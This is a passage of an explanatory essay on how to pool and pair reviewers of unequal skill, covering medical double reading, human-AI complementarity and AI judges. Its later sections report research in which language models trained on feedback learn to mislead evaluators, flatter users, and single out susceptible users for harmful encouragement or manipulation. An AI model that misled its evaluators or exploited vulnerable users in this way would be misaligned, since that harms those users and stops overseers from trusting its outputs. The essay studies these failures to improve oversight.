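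In slides for the Good Judgment Project, Chen adds that contribution weights work best when the crowd contains real expertise, for instance from training or teamwork. Their main attraction for AI oversight is that they reward the reviewer who catches what others miss. But an organisation can calculate them only on cases where it eventually learns the answer.

### Pooling doctors of similar accuracy

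In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), Ralf Kurvers and colleagues examined when a group of doctors diagnoses breast and skin cancer more accurately than its best member. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* explains the two rules they used to combine the doctors' independent diagnoses. One takes the diagnosis that most doctors give, and the other takes that of the most confident doctor. With either rule, groups tended to beat their best member when the doctors were about equally accurate, but the best doctor did better alone when their accuracy varied more.

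This pattern follows from Condorcet's arithmetic for the majority rule. If three doctors make independent errors and two of them are right 70% of the time, a majority vote beats the third doctor alone only if the third is right less than about 84% of the time. The majority is right 82.6% of the time if the third doctor is right 80% of the time, and 86.8% if the third is right 90% of the time. Kurvers and colleagues recommend grouping doctors by similar accuracy, so a hospital would first have to measure each doctor's accuracy.

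Pooling still helps when nobody knows who the best judges are. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms using a majority rule and two quorum rules, which recall a woman once enough readers flag her. Each rule caught more cancers and produced fewer false alarms than single radiologists did, a combination that one radiologist can't achieve by changing their threshold for recall.

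Pooling also makes results depend less on who reviews a case. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, found that groups differed less from one another than individuals did in cancer diagnosis, fingerprint analysis and forecasting. A platform that wants to treat similar posts alike may value this consistency even if its best moderator is more accurate than the group.

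Job titles are a poor way to choose the best judges. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined physicians' diagnoses of online cases into weighted lists. Pairs of physicians were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. These were written cases with structured information, so specialists may have had less chance to use what they know from examining patients.

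### The dispute over Cooke's weights

The longest debate about performance weighting is over a method by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Analysts use it when they need experts to estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as the risk of a volcanic eruption or a nuclear accident. Each expert gives a range for every quantity, usually with a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. The experts also give ranges for about ten seed questions, whose answers the analysts already know.

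Cooke scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall inside and outside the expert's ranges as often as they should. Information measures how narrow those ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is too low get no weight. One or two experts often have most of the influence.

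These weights usually beat equal weights on the seed questions, but that is a weak test because the same questions determined the weights. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen retested the method by leaving out one seed question at a time, calculating the weights from the rest and predicting the missing answer. The weights still did better more often than not, but not often enough to rule out luck. Cooke objected that this test is unfair to his method. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question.

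Abigail Colson and Cooke responded to the broader criticism in 2017 with 33 newer studies. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good.

However, the combined score multiplies statistical accuracy by information. On new questions, the performance-weighted ranges were less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones but scored higher because they were much narrower. An engineer choosing between designs may prefer a narrow range that is slightly overconfident, while a regulator who wants to know how bad an accident could be may prefer a wide range that contains the truth as often as it should. The studies therefore support Cooke's weights for some purposes but don't show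 that equal weights are worse in general.

Budescu and Chen read the earlier comparisons as generally favourable to Cooke, but they also cite Soll and Larrick's warning that weights based on a test tend to concentrate influence in a few people, which is risky when the test differs from the real task. Seed questions about past eruptions may closely resemble questions about future ones, but seeded errors invented by a company's staff may have much less in common with the mistakes of its next AI model.

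### Which rule suits which panel

A simple vote is the best rule for a wide range of panels. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* shows when it matches the optimal weighted vote. For five independent judges, it does so as long as the three weakest have more combined weight than the two strongest. If the three weakest are each right 70% of the time, the two strongest can each be right up to 78% of the time before weighting would change any verdict. It takes about 240 test cases per judge to distinguish 78% accuracy from 70% with reasonable confidence. A company that has tested its reviewers on only a few dozen cases and found no large gaps between them should give their votes equal weight.

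Weighting is worthwhile when judges differ more in skill, their records are long, and everyone has to review the cases anyway. This is common with forecasts and archives of old verdicts, where recalculating the weights takes almost no work. The weights should be based on scores shrunk toward the group average, and judges who make the same mistakes should share influence among themselves. One judge should decide alone only if a long record shows a lead in skill so large that the others combined could not outweigh it.

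When each review costs money, choosing reviewers usually makes more sense than weighting them. Suppose a company has 50 reviewers whose true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and it tests each on 40 cases. The top scorer will be right about 83% of the time. If reviewers' errors are independent, a majority vote of five random reviewers will be right about 84% of the time, while a majority vote of the five top scorers, who average about 80% each, will be right about 94% of the time. A majority vote of all 50 would be right more than 99% of the time, but would cost ten times as much as a panel of five.

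The comparison changes when reviewers make the same errors. If one output in five fools nearly everyone, the vote of all 50 will be right at most about 80% of the time, and five reviewers who scored well on ordinary outputs will do no better. The company would gain more from finding the few people who judge the misleading outputs correctly, but if it puts one of them on a panel of five and counts votes, the other four will outvote that person. It has to recognise which outputs need that person's knowledge, as the video about meiosis needed a biologist, and let that person decide those.

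## How should reviewers be paired with each other and with AI?

Few organisations can afford a panel of five for every case. Many breast screening programmes use two readers, and a company might have one person and one AI system check each output. Two judges who disagree can't settle the matter by voting, so the organisation needs a rule for disagreements.

### Three rules for two readers

The organisation can flag a case if either reader flags it, flag it only if both do, or let a third reader settle disagreements. Suppose each reader catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, and their mistakes are independent. Both readers miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the first rule catches 91% of errors. Both pass a sound output 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the same rule wrongly flags 9.75% of sound outputs.

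The table applies each rule to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 contain an error. The third reader is as good as the other two.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 5% | 35 | 48 | 1,000 |
| Either flags | 91% | 9.75% | 46 | 93 | 2,000 |
| Both flag | 49% | 0.25% | 25 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Third reader settles disagreements | 78% | 0.7% | 39 | 7 | 2,111 |

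The second reader adds information under the either-flags rule. A single reader who lowered their threshold for flagging until they wrongly flagged 9.75% of sound outputs would catch only about 81% of errors.

Having a third person read only the 111 outputs on which the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority vote of three. The either-flags rule catches about six more errors than this but raises 86 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does at least 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. Requiring both readers to flag an output makes sense when a false alarm does a lot of harm, for example by shutting down a service.

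### Cancers that both readers miss

These figures are too optimistic if readers share blind spots. Suppose every reader misses the same one error in five, and each independently catches 87.5% of the rest, which is still 70% overall. Two readers then catch 98% of the visible errors, or 79% of all errors. The second reader adds nine percentage points instead of 21.

*Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) gives catch rates from three screening programmes with 3.2 million examinations in total. The last column shows the catch rate pairs would have had if their misses had been independent.

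| Programme | One reader | Pair, either flags | Pair, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm region, Sweden | 63.0% | 70.3% | 86% |
| England | 78.2% | 83.0% | 95% |
| Norway | 70.2% | 81.6% | 91% |

In Sweden and England, the second reader found less than a third as many additional cancers as we would expect if the two readers' misses were independent. The Swedish figures are what we would expect if 29% of cancers were invisible to both readers and each reader caught 88% of the rest. Some of that 29% probably did not show on the mammogram, because the researchers count a cancer as missed if it appears before the next screening. The researchers also did not know which second readers could see the first reader's opinion, and seeing it would make the two agree more often.

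In practice, when only one reader flags a case, the readers usually discuss it. von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, followed 54,808 women in the Copenhagen region. When two readers disagreed, they discussed the case and brought in a third if necessary. Alone, the first readers caught 65.6% of cancers and the second readers 61.6%. After discussion, they caught 72.0%. The false-alarm rate after discussion was 2.4%, the same as for the second readers alone and lower than the first readers' 2.9%.

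The published counts imply that discussion also led readers to dismiss 18 of the 434 cancers that at least one of them had flagged, out of 578 in total. The comparison with single reading has a weakness too, because someone who knows that a colleague will check the same image may read it differently from someone working alone.

### Pairing readers by their records

Breast screening programmes usually pair readers at random. Gommers and colleagues wanted to know whether choosing the pairs would help. Real records can't show this because only two people read each mammogram, so the researchers built a statistical model that gives each reader a tendency to flag and each case a level of difficulty, and fitted it to the real verdicts and disagreements. They then simulated a year of screening in which 16 readers a day formed eight pairs, and counted a case as flagged if either reader flagged it.

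These are the results for Sweden. The catch rates differ from the observed ones because the simulation used different pairs.

| Pairing | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.95% | 4.74% |
| Similar false-alarm rates | 66.81% | 4.50% |
| Similar catch rates | 64.72% | 4.67% |
| Opposite false-alarm rates | 67.87% | 4.80% |
| Opposite catch rates | 67.99% | 4.75% |

In all three programmes, pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates reduced false alarms slightly (from 5.76% to 5.51% in England and from 8.30% to 8.03% in Norway), while pairing readers with similar catch rates significantly lowered the catch rate. Pairing opposites did no better than random pairing.

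The either-flags rule explains this pattern. The number of cases a pair flags is the first reader's flags plus the second reader's, minus the cases that both flag. Re-pairing the same readers doesn't change how many cases each one flags, only how many both flag. That overlap is largest when readers who flag a lot read together.

Suppose four readers have false-alarm rates of 2%, 2%, 8% and 8%, their mistakes are independent, and a pair flags an image if either reader does. Pairing the two 2% readers together and the two 8% readers together gives an average false-alarm rate of 9.66%. Putting one of each in every pair gives 9.84%. Pairing similar readers lowers the rate by only 0.18 points here, though it would lower it more if the 8% readers tended to raise false alarms on the same images.

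When both readers flag the same real cancer, the second flag adds nothing. Suppose four readers have catch rates of 50%, 50%, 90% and 90%. Pairing readers with equal rates produces one pair that catches 75% of cancers and another that catches 99%, an average of 87%. Pairing each weaker reader with a stronger one raises the average to 95%. An ideal pair would therefore have similar false-alarm rates and different catch rates. Such pairs are hard to find, because readers who catch more cancers also tend to flag more healthy women.

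Opposite pairing should in theory raise the catch rate, but random pairing already mixes strong and weak readers fairly well. The researchers also split the readers at the median and paired the lowest in the bottom half with the lowest in the top half, then the second lowest in each half, and so on, so they did not use the sharpest contrasts.

Pairing similar reviewers has a small benefit, and it comes before the consensus stage, which the model leaves out. So the programme would mainly save discussion time. It might also miss some cancers. The Swedish catch rate fell by 1.1 points. That fall is within the margin of error, but if it is real, similar pairing would miss one more cancer for every 42 false alarms it avoids. The English catch rate did not fall.

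Gommers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an AI second reader would be easier to match because its threshold can be set to suit the human reader.

### What people add to an AI's verdicts

The same questions about overlap arise when one of the two judges is an AI system. People and AI are complementary if their combined verdicts are more accurate than those of the better judge alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on 3,957 questions from eight data sets. Some were about whether an AI assistant had deceived its user or whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task. Others tested facts, reasoning or cultural knowledge. In total, 416 people recruited online gave 35,613 judgements, with three people answering each question in each condition.

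Without help, the most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. They often failed on different questions:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the committee would therefore score 78.0%. Shi and colleagues call this a large opportunity, but the figure overstates what the committees add. About half of the questions had only two possible answers. If all the questions had two, a coin toss would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, and someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet and the coin would score 83%. The gap between Sonnet's 65.3% and 78.0% is useful only if someone can tell when the committee is right.

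The less accurate of two possible partners for an AI model can be the more useful one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate overall than the committees, but the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight data sets. The correlation in which questions each got right was also lower between committees and models (0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60).

Some of the committees' corrections came from applying a different threshold than Sonnet. On one group of household tasks, they correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and accepted two unsafe tasks that Sonnet refused. But they also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and accepted only one safe task that Sonnet refused. The committees were more cautious than Sonnet, so a developer could get part of the benefit of using them by making Sonnet more cautious. When judging AI agents'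 reports about insider trading, the committees were more lenient than Sonnet. They cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet wrongly called deceptive, but missed four deceptive ones that it caught.

The researchers looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They dropped several others because AI was already too good at them. On one of these, finding backdoors in code, the model scored 95.8%, so a person could correct at most 4.2% of its verdicts. The results therefore apply to tasks that are still hard for AI.

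### When help makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet gave people up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

AI help barely changed the committees' overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's breakdown. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list. On Gemini's errors, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the breakdown. The committees did better on questions the AI got right, which offset these losses in the average. Always choosing the better of the committee's answer and Sonnet's own answer would give 78.0% accuracy without the list, but only about 72.4%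 with it.

In one example, an AI assistant told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. The correct answer was that this reply was deceptive, and all three unaided people said so. Sonnet gave a 95% probability to "not deceptive". Its list also included the right answer, with a reason, but two of the three people who saw the list chose the wrong one. Shi and colleagues picked this example because the effect was unusually large, but the pattern was common. On deception questions where the answer Sonnet rated most likely was wrong and its list contained the right one, people who chose from the list were right only 11% of the time.

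The researchers ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the household tasks without help, while 43 had Gemini's breakdown, so a few unusually good or careless people could have shifted some results. The helpers also could not search the web, although the models could when they answered the factual questions alone. This probably explains part of a 26-point drop in accuracy on one factual data set. Still, both kinds of help had the same effect on the AI's errors, and that effect fits the earlier experiments in which physicians and teachers stuck too closely to an AI's suggestion.

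We can learn little from the experiment about differences in skill between people, because the appendix reports individual results only as averages. Committees scored 71.0% on the cultural questions, compared with 60.2% for the average person, but 46.9% on the deception questions, compared with 45.8%. A vote adds little when most people are wrong about the same things. Each person gave an average of 86 judgements, about 30 of them on questions that Sonnet got wrong. If people differ as much as the 200 reviewers in the earlier example, those 30 judgements would measure each person's ability to correct Sonnet with a reliability of just under 0.6. That would be enough for a first look at whether some people resist bad advice.

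Other kinds of help may do less damage. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, *Human-AI complementarity: A goal for amplified oversight* (2026), in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when it showed them search results and evidence but not its verdict. People who see only the evidence can still reach a different answer from the AI's.

Physicians in the heart-sound experiment gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, but this did not protect them. An organisation that asks reviewers to do the same should therefore record the first answer and count it as a separate vote.

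### Panels of AI judges

AI judgements are cheap, so a company might add AI judges instead of people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested this with 32 models on three sets of 1,000 language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

The 32 models were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49 by the formula in the last section. Li and colleagues also compared the spread of the panel's answers with the spread among the hundred people. By this measure, the panel did as well as two to four people picked at random, and they estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would do hardly any better.

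Because the answer key is the majority human answer, some of the models' shared "errors" may be cases where the models were right and most people were wrong. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models answer alike than that they are wrong.

Choosing a more diverse panel of models helped a little. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. On all four data sets, some replacement improved both the panel's accuracy and its diversity. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the ones they added ranked between 15th and 32nd. But accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. The researchers also chose the replacements using the same questions they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions.

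A person whose errors differ from the models' may therefore add more to a panel than another ten models would. The experiment with Sonnet's list showed that this is no longer true if the person works from one of those models' answers.

### AI and human reviews of research papers

On some tasks, AI reviewers may be so good that even excellent human reviewers add little. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 draft papers. The drafts came from a Harvard service that pays chosen experts to write detailed, constructive feedback before authors submit to a journal. In a survey answered by 74 authors, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality.

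Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared each of the 134 human reviews with the AI review of the same draft. GPT-5.5 compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no winner. Three former journal editors, who did not know which review was AI-written, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

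The AI reviews were also more accurate. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments (5%) in the AI reviews were wrong when checked against the manuscripts, compared with 152 of 956 (16%) in the human reviews.

Critics object mainly to the judges. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) points out that AI models think alike, and that editors who have not read a paper closely can't assess the scientific depth of a review. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) adds that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that an AI model generated the criteria for comparing reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. Erz still believes AI models are excellent at reviewing papers.

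King and Worthington anticipated some of this. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews stayed ahead when the human reviews were rewritten in an AI's style, and when only reviews of similar length were compared. GPT-5.5 still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs when it had the full manuscript. These checks make it unlikely that style or length explains the result, but Claude and GPT-5.5 may still judge papers by the same criteria, which the work on AI panels makes plausible. The editors' verdicts don't have that problem, but they cover only ten pairs of reviews.

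Evidence from authors, who know their own papers well, is more mixed. Heng Li describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26 in which authors preferred AI reviews on more criteria than they preferred human ones, but complained that the AI reviews were verbose, nitpicked and showed weak big-picture judgement. In another study, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors may favour reviews that ask for less work.

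The answer also depends on which human reviewer the AI is compared with. In the CMU Paper Reviewer project, expert scientists assessed every criticism in a set of reviews. GPT-5.2, an older model, matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers and the lowest-rated one on 73.4%. Part of that gap is luck, because one reviewer would be rated highest on each paper even if all were equally skilled, but replacing a weak reviewer with AI is clearly safer than replacing a strong one.

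King and Worthington's comparison measures which single review is better. An organisation that already has an AI review needs to know whether a human review would reveal serious faults that the AI missed. A person whose reviews lose every comparison could still find a fatal flaw that the AI missed. To measure this, researchers would have to count the valid faults that only the human reviewer found.

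### Which cases should go to the best reviewers?

Skilled people's time is limited, so an organisation should spend it on cases where they improve the outcome most. Suppose an AI system gives a first verdict on every case and a reviewer can overturn it. Letting the reviewer decide reduces the number of errors if

chance that the AI is wrong × share of wrong verdicts corrected > chance that the AI is right × share of right verdicts overturned

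The table compares a strong reviewer, who corrects 70% of the AI's wrong verdicts and overturns 5% of its right ones, with an ordinary reviewer, who corrects 45% and overturns 15%. It shows how many more correct verdicts there are per 100 cases when each has the final say.

| Cases | Strong reviewer | Ordinary reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong 2% of the time | −3.5 | −13.8 |
| AI wrong 30% of the time | +17.5 | +3.0 |

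The strong reviewer reduces errors when the AI is wrong more than about 7% of the time, while the ordinary reviewer does so only when the AI is wrong more than 25% of the time. On easy cases, both reviewers add more errors than they fix.

This changes when leaving a wrong verdict in place does ten times as much harm as overturning a right one. The strong reviewer is then worth using whenever the AI is wrong more than 0.7% of the time, and the ordinary reviewer whenever it is wrong more than 3.2% of the time. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the organisation should therefore send these high-stakes cases to the strong reviewer, or leave them unreviewed if the strong reviewer is unavailable.

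It is harder to know where the AI is likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues found that the AI's own confidence is a poor guide. They tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each, using confidence to choose between the person and the AI was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two. Across all the held-out questions, the best combination of Sonnet and unaided committees scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Choosing perfectly between the two on each question would have scored 79.1%.

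Two quite different methods of choosing when to follow a committee did worst on the tasks most relevant to safety. One was based on how consistent the AI's answers were, and the other on the content of the question. Both missed about 59% of the corrections that committees could have made on the deception, sabotage and household-task questions, compared with 3% to 4% on the other data sets. On unsafe household tasks, the consistency method failed to use 39 correct committee verdicts because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. An organisation that shows people only the cases on which its AI is unsure will never find errors like these.

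Another option is to assign cases by type, for example by sending a strong reviewer every approval of a dangerous action. This requires checking, for each AI system, which types need a strong reviewer. Shi and colleagues used an earlier experiment to write rules about where people beat AI, then gave the rules to a model that decided whether a person or the AI should answer each question. This approach scored about one point worse than using the AI for every question, though with only eight data sets the difference could be due to chance.

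Disagreement between two reviewers is also a useful signal, because the best reviewer can cover much more work by judging only the disputed cases. Suppose the two readers from the start of this section each catch 70% of errors, and a better reader catches 85% with a false-alarm rate of 3%. If the better reader settles their disagreements, the three together catch 84.7% of errors. They would catch the same share if the better reader were one of the first two and an ordinary reader settled disagreements, because the order of the readers doesn't change the majority vote. But as the third reader, the better one sees only 111 of every 1,000 cases, and can cover nine times as much work. This assumes that disputed cases are no harder for the third reader than other cases, which is optimistic.

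A third reader who sees only disputed cases never sees the errors that the first two both miss. The organisation therefore needs to give its best reviewers a random sample of the cases on which everyone, including the AI, agreed. Errors are rare among these cases, so it is worth sampling more heavily where an error would do the most harm. The reviewers should see these cases mixed with disputed ones and without the earlier verdicts, so that they can't tell which answer everyone else gave.

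## What does an AI learn when its judges differ in skill?

A reviewer who misses an error in a finished AI output lets one error through. Missing errors during training can do more damage, because the AI may learn to make more of the mistakes its judges overlook.

### Where the judge's identity gets lost

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the first section introduced, a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict which ones annotators (judges who supply training data) prefer. The standard formula is

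chance that an annotator prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

where the lead is answer 1's score minus answer 2's. The developer then trains the AI system to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps the system close to its earlier behaviour, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains.

The formula doesn't include the annotator's identity. If 73% of votes go to answer 1, the reward model gives it a lead of one point, whether every annotator found the choice difficult or 73% of them saw that answer 2 was wrong and the other 27% were always fooled by it. Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS* that standard training drops the annotator's identity at this step. It can also be lost earlier. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) describe methods that first take a majority vote, after which a three-to-two vote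 counts as much as a five-to-none vote.

According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, RLHF assumes that combining the votes of annotators who disagree recovers the true preference. This assumption is reasonable if annotators make scattered mistakes, but not if many of them make the same one.

### When fooling some judges pays

Suppose an honest answer wins approval from every judge 60% of the time. A polished wrong answer wins approval 95% of the time from susceptible judges, who can't see through it, and 30% of the time from the rest. If a share f of the judges is susceptible, the wrong answer's average approval is

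0.95 × f + 0.30 × (1 − f) = 0.30 + 0.65 × f

This is higher than 60% once f exceeds 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. The table shows average approval for three strategies.

| Susceptible judges | Honest answer to everyone | Wrong answer to everyone | Wrong answer to susceptible judges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 31.3% | 60.7% |
| 30% | 60% | 49.5% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 62.5% | 77.5% |

A system that can't tell judges apart must treat them all alike. If 30% of judges are susceptible, honesty beats arguing for the wrong answer by more than ten points, but if half are, arguing for the wrong answer is better by 2.5 points. Even a small lead matters because training keeps pushing the system towards the highest-scoring strategy, as far as the penalty allows. Replacing a few susceptible judges with skilled ones could therefore reverse what the system learns. Irving and Askell similarly conjecture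 that whether debate helps or misleads depends on the judge's ability.

If the system can tell which judges are susceptible, it gains from misleading them, however few there are. In practice it would have to guess from clues. It gains from giving a particular judge the wrong answer if the chance that this judge is susceptible is above the same 46%. When 30% of judges are susceptible, a clue that is twice as common among them as among the others is enough. When only 2% are, the clue has to be about 42 times as common, so a small minority is fairly safe unless something clearly identifies its members.

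### Training that made people worse at spotting wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how people judged a model's answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python, checked their skills, and paid them more for correct judgements. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

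The rewards imitated human judgement. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers rejected before training | After training | Evaluators who made more errors after training |
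|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% | 71% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% | 76% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% | 90% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote code that was harder to read, and even their faulty programs often passed the evaluators' tests. Most evaluators did worse, so the result can't be explained by a few gullible people. But Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less able evaluators, so their experiment doesn't show whether skill protects evaluators from being misled.

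Rewarding correctness directly did improve the model, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem.

In a later replication attempt, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward was more flawed than the original paper revealed. The reward model never saw the story, and the model in training saw such a short extract that it lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. Training could therefore hardly teach it to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

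When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but removed the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, since real evaluators also work with limited information.

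The replication covered only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests on people. The evaluators in 2024 were worse at judging the trained models' answers, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to what happens in ordinary training. The replication is also relevant to unequal judges, because a reward model that hasn't read the story is an extreme case of an unskilled judge. The system learned to be accurate only once that judge could check its answers, but the system also got the story back, so the better judge may not be the only reason it improved.

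Other evidence supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased four kinds of misleading language on a shopping benchmark, including weasel words and unverified claims. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

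### Models that single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the other case in the approval example, where the system can tell judges apart. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a user tells a chatbot therapist that they are tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Susceptible users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do it, while the others rewarded sound advice.

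Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the change. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios. But in a ticket-booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking instead.

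The simulation made susceptible users easy to recognise, because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the differences were less obvious, but real users may be harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues did not test real people, and say that doing so would have been costly and might have raised ethical problems.

Their result applies less to paid annotators. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. The 46% threshold applies to this situation. The main exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves and reveal something about who they are.

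Later research shows that models use such clues when given a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told 15 models to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise have recommended. Twelve used a customer's distress or money troubles to push it. Among nine open models with an explicit goal, the share of replies that exploited what the customer had said was 6.7 percentage points higher when the customer was anxious than when the customer was calm. Money troubles raised it by 10.4 points. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the option. The behaviour came from a business's instructions and not from training on feedback, so the study does not replicate Williams and colleagues' result. But it makes one step of their argument more plausible, since today's models can already recognise a vulnerable person from a single sentence.

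### Screening annotators

The most direct remedy is to use fewer susceptible judges. According to *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), many platforms test annotators on questions with known answers, although this costs money and such questions are often unavailable.

An imperfect test may be enough. Suppose half of 100 applicants are susceptible, and a test rejects half of the susceptible ones and a tenth of the others. Of the 70 who remain, 25 (36%) are susceptible. The wrong answer's average approval falls from 62.5% to about 53%, and honesty becomes the better strategy. But the test has to include polished mistakes. If it contains only careless ones, it may reject both groups at the same rate, leaving half of the remaining annotators susceptible. A company also can't screen its users, so testing doesn't help with training on their ratings.

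AI laboratories have disclosed a little about how they choose annotators. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI described a screening test that scored applicants partly on how often they ranked answers the way its researchers did. An applicant who shares the researchers' blind spots would do well on such a test. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three papers from OpenAI and Anthropic in which annotators and researchers disagreed between 23% and 37% of the time. Those three papers date from 2020 and 2022, so they are weak evidence of current practice, and a disagreement rate doesn't show who was right. Outsiders often can't investigate further because, as Huang and colleagues note, many public data sets leave out annotators' identities.

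### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A developer who keeps the identities can add a reliability parameter for each annotator to the standard formula:

chance that an annotator prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−reliability × lead))

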